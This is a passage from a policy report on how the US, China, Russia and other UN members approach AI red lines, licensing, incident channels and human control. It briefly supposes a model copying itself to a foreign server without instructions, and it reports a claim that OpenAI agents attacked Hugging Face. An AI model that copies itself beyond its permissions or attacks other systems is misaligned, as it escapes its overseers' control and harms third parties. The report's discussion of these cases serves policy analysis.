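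Trump and Kratsios were both firmer in 2026. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and that he wanted to encourage the technology and "not rein it in" (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global governance structure. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) also quotes his warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

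These speeches do not make clear whether the administration objects to bans, to duties or to any international body. It does not seem to object to duties as such, since it conducts its own model reviews and has set a deadline for developers to hire safety auditors. It also does not oppose every ban, since Trump offered to help enforce one.

Opposition to international bodies explains most of the speeches, but not why the United States stayed out of the Paris Call, which creates no new body and has no legal force. It also doesn't explain why the United States resists binding rules on autonomous weapons even without a new agency to enforce them.

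A better explanation may be that the administration accepts limits it can set, interpret and lift by itself. It controls the reviews at home, and under Trump's offer it would lead the work on verifying the biological weapons ban. If so, the United States would not join an agreement that let other governments judge whether American companies had complied, even one with fewer bans or lighter duties. The two countries could still adopt matching rules in their own laws, leaving each government in charge of its own companies.

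The United States has explicitly rejected a pause and international control of AI. It has not responded to any particular red line for frontier models.

### China

China's position sounds like the opposite, because it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke at the same Council meeting as Kratsios. Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) summarises his main points:

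- every country may choose AI technology, products and services according to its own needs
- exclusive technology blocs that force countries to pick a side harm development and make systems incompatible
- countries should encourage open-source AI
- governments should keep improving regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and crack down on misuse by terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs
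- humans must always have the final decision when armed forces use AI, and nobody should use such weapons against civilians or in indiscriminate attacks.

The last two points come closest to red lines. Both concern how people use AI, and most governments would accept them. Fu proposed no limit on a model's capabilities. A Chinese company could build a model that copies itself without permission and still follow every point on this list, as long as no terrorist or army misused the model.

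Nine days earlier, Chinese authorities had released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Zhang, it contains an updated classification of risks and recommendations on technical countermeasures and governance. These recommendations are weaker than duties because developers can ignore them. The day after the release, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China would hold to the "bottom line of security". In Chinese politics, a bottom line is a limit one must not fall below, much like a red line, but the spokesperson did not specify where it lies.

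China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization is a platform for cooperation, so China's support for it does not imply support for red lines or inspections.

China regulates AI more strictly at home than its UN speeches might suggest. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) mentions China's binding rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content. Since 2023, many chatbots have also had to pass a security assessment and be registered before companies can offer them to the public. This requirement works much like a licence to deploy, although the assessments mostly concern what a chatbot may say. Some of the duties China imposes are therefore "binding law", but they address few of the dangers on the Beijing scientists' list.

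Fu returned to the subject on 24 November, when the Council debated technology and conflict. He asked members to protect "the legitimate rights of all countries to use technology for peaceful purposes", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The wording resembles the right to civilian nuclear energy in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that right comes with inspections, and Fu mentions no similar condition in the reported remarks.

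### Russia

Russia wants humans to keep control of AI but wants each government to decide what that requires. According to 尚 and 谭, Russia's deputy ambassador told the September 2026 meeting that human control was the first step in reducing the risks and that states should set the controls at national level. He wanted any international dialogue to be inclusive, between governments, and based on consensus.

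On these terms, two countries could both promise human control and mean different things, and neither could accuse the other of a breach. One might require an operator who can shut a model down immediately, while the other might only require a manager to have approved the project. The demand for consensus would also let Russia veto any common definition, as it can in the weapons talks in Geneva.

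Its earlier statements help explain the emphasis on national decisions. In December 2024 it warned the Council against imposing Western-led rules, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. In September 2025 its representative doubted that AI in general belonged on the Council's agenda, and complained that Western states were overrepresented there.

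In the same debate in which Kratsios criticised talk of existential risk, however, the Russian representative warned that a race to develop uncontrolled technology could, like the arms race, "pose an existential risk to humanity's future". Governments can evidently share a fear of catastrophe without wanting common rules. Russia has endorsed the principle of human control, but this isn't support for a prohibition because the principle forbids nothing specific. Russia also rejects international duties, since it reserves the setting of duties for national governments.

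### What the rivals have agreed

The United States and China have made two narrow agreements on AI. In one, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published this in its own account of the meeting, but neither signed a joint text, so the agreement shows only a little more state support than a mention in a speech.

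The two leaders' agreement that humans should control the decision to launch nuclear weapons is a use red line, because no safeguard would make it acceptable for an AI to launch them. It has no tier of uses that are allowed but regulated, and the leaders could agree on it without inspectors, definitions or duties for companies. They probably gave up little, as neither country is known to have planned to hand that decision to AI. The agreement also covers only the decision itself. An AI that misread radar signals and convinced a president that an attack was under way would not violate it, because a human would still give the order.

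The second agreement came on 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. Unlike the nuclear agreement, it contains no prohibition. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. The published terms on AI are short:

- The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next high-level exchange on the risks and benefits of advanced AI by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence' dialogue* (2026)).
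- China announced a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

The two versions agree on substance but use different names for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Xinhua's announcement still calls it AI. Used this way, "super intelligence" means roughly what is usually called AI, so the name of the dialogue doesn't show that the two governments are discussing the far more capable systems that campaigners want to ban.

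The channel is weaker than a duty to report incidents. Schwab and colleagues look for four elements in such a duty, and the announcements provide only a recipient, since each government can now contact the other. The announcements don't define an AI incident or set a deadline or a penalty. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, which sounds closer to a duty to report.

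Suppose the example model, while running in California, copied itself to a server in Shanghai without instructions. American officials could use the channel to warn China and ask it to switch off the server. The published terms would not require them to do so, or require the developer to tell the American government first. A warning could still keep Chinese officials from mistaking the intrusion for a deliberate attack.

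*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, with Xi, who said AI must develop under human control. They still agreed on the channel, which did not require a shared view of how dangerous AI is, though a ban on a particular AI ability probably would.

### What other states asked for

The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 general debate raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. According to the UN's own account, the main questions were control, accountability and equitable access. The 128 statements include Trump's rejection of international control as well as appeals for regulation, so the count is weak evidence of support for either bans or duties.

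In the speeches that news agencies reported, leaders had different priorities for AI. France's President Macron wanted every region to develop its own computing power and language models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses. Brazil's President Lula called for regulation of AI and large technology companies. South Korea's President Lee Jae Myung worried mostly about unequal distribution of the benefits. Ukraine's President Zelenskyy asked for human control over machines on the battlefield before it was too late. None of these leaders is reported to have named a red line for frontier models.

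The UN transcript of the Council's September 2025 debate includes full statements from 13 of the 15 members, which allows a more precise count. The table covers all members except Russia and France.

| Request | Members that made it |
|---|---|
| A ban on some military AI | China, Pakistan, Panama, Sierra Leone |
| A ban on an ability of frontier models | None |
| Common rules, standards or safeguards of some kind | All except the United States |
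| A specific check on developers | Panama |
| A new international organisation for AI | China |
| Wider access to AI or help in building capacity | Algeria, China, Pakistan, Panama, Sierra Leone, Somalia |

The classification involves some judgement. Algeria wanted humans to make every decision to use lethal force, and Denmark said humans must control AI-enabled weapons. Both positions come close to a ban on some military AI. Greece cited the institutions that earlier generations built for nuclear energy and wanted "new mechanisms" for AI, but did not describe any.

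Most requests for common rules were vague. Panama's was the most specific, calling for independent audits of AI systems and arguing that private developers cannot continue to escape public scrutiny. No member mentioned licensing or safety cases. The debate was about peace and security, which partly explains why the proposed bans all concerned armed conflict. Bengio had just told the members about the campaign for red lines on unacceptable AI risks, but none of the 13 took up the idea for civilian models.

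All four members that wanted a ban also asked for common rules and wider access. This is only weak evidence that bans and duties attract support together, since a speaker can ask for everything without making any concessions. A negotiator would learn more from what these governments were prepared to give up.

Leaders from outside the Council made similar requests later in the debate. Poland's president wanted the Council to lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict, and Kyrgyzstan's president called for international standards, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Based on these speeches, most of these states score "mention in a speech" for some form of regulation but remain at "no reply" for prohibitions on frontier models.

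### Whether licensing would lock developing countries out

Many developing countries fear that a few states and companies will control AI and that everyone else will depend on them. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism" in Africa. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, pointed out that the continent has 18% of the world's population but 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Pakistan's defence minister wanted to stop AI from becoming a tool of coercion or technological monopoly.

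None of them criticised licensing by name, but the fear leads naturally to the objection that licensing could protect the companies already ahead. It could do so in three ways.

Part of the problem is cost. Suppose the safety tests and paperwork for a licence cost $2 million per model. That would add 0.4% to the bill for a company that spends $500 million on training, but 50% for universities that spend $4 million on a model for African languages.

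A licence may also depend on a competent national regulator. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, members would refuse to sell chips to countries whose regulators are inadequate. Attaf said that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary regulations on information technology. Many of the others might therefore lose access to chips at first, even if nobody there was building anything dangerous.

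Finally, the countries that host frontier developers would decide which models the rest of the world may use. Fu had raised this problem in December 2024, when he told the Council that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI. In China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024), he compares AI to a pie that a small group must not divide among themselves. China has its own interest in this argument because it is the main target of American controls on chip exports, but the argument may still be right for smaller countries.

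Supporters of licensing can answer the cost problem with a high compute threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, the universities' $4 million would buy two million hours, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Their model would be well below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the EU's strictest duties and for licences under the Sanders and Casar bill. But it would need a licence under the 10^24 FLOP threshold that Trager and colleagues gave as an example, and MIRI's draft treaty would ban it. Whether licensing excludes poorer countries therefore depends greatly on the threshold and on how far regulators later lower it.

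Trager and colleagues would let the international organisation monitor firms directly in countries without strong regulators. A small government would save the expense of building an inspectorate but would have to admit foreign inspectors.

A high threshold does not reduce dependence on foreign frontier models. China and Hugging Face both recommend open-source AI, which countries can run and adapt without a foreign company's permission. Delangue told the Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, his company used a Chinese model in its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions. But a licence for a model with published weights would be hard to enforce after release, since the regulator cannot recall the copies. A country that wanted both strict licences and open frontier models would have to compromise substantially on one of them.

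Yejin Choi, a Stanford University computer scientist who briefed the Council with Bengio in 2025, suggested making advanced AI cheaper to build. She wanted public funding for smaller models that learn from less data, and shared computing power for countries that lack it. This would help poorer countries most, but it would also weaken any rule based on a compute threshold, because more developers could build capable models below it.

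The United States and China mainly offer other countries help with AI. Kratsios promoted an American programme to export complete packages of AI technology, including chips, for allies and trading partners to build their own systems on. China promised developing countries 200 training and capacity-building programmes and leads a UN group of countries on the subject. In May, Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, told that group that AI matters greatly for the UN's development goals and that its governance must keep pace with the technology. Neither Kratsios nor the Chinese minister who announced the programmes made the help conditional on testing models, reporting accidents or banning anything.

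Some governments see no conflict between regulation and access. Panama asked for "equal access and effective regulation." Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework because a few countries and companies hold so much power over everyone else. For such governments, rules are a way to gain influence over companies they could not control alone. They might accept licensing if they helped write the criteria and could use the licensed models. That arrangement would be closer to the nuclear bargain than anything the United States or China has offered.
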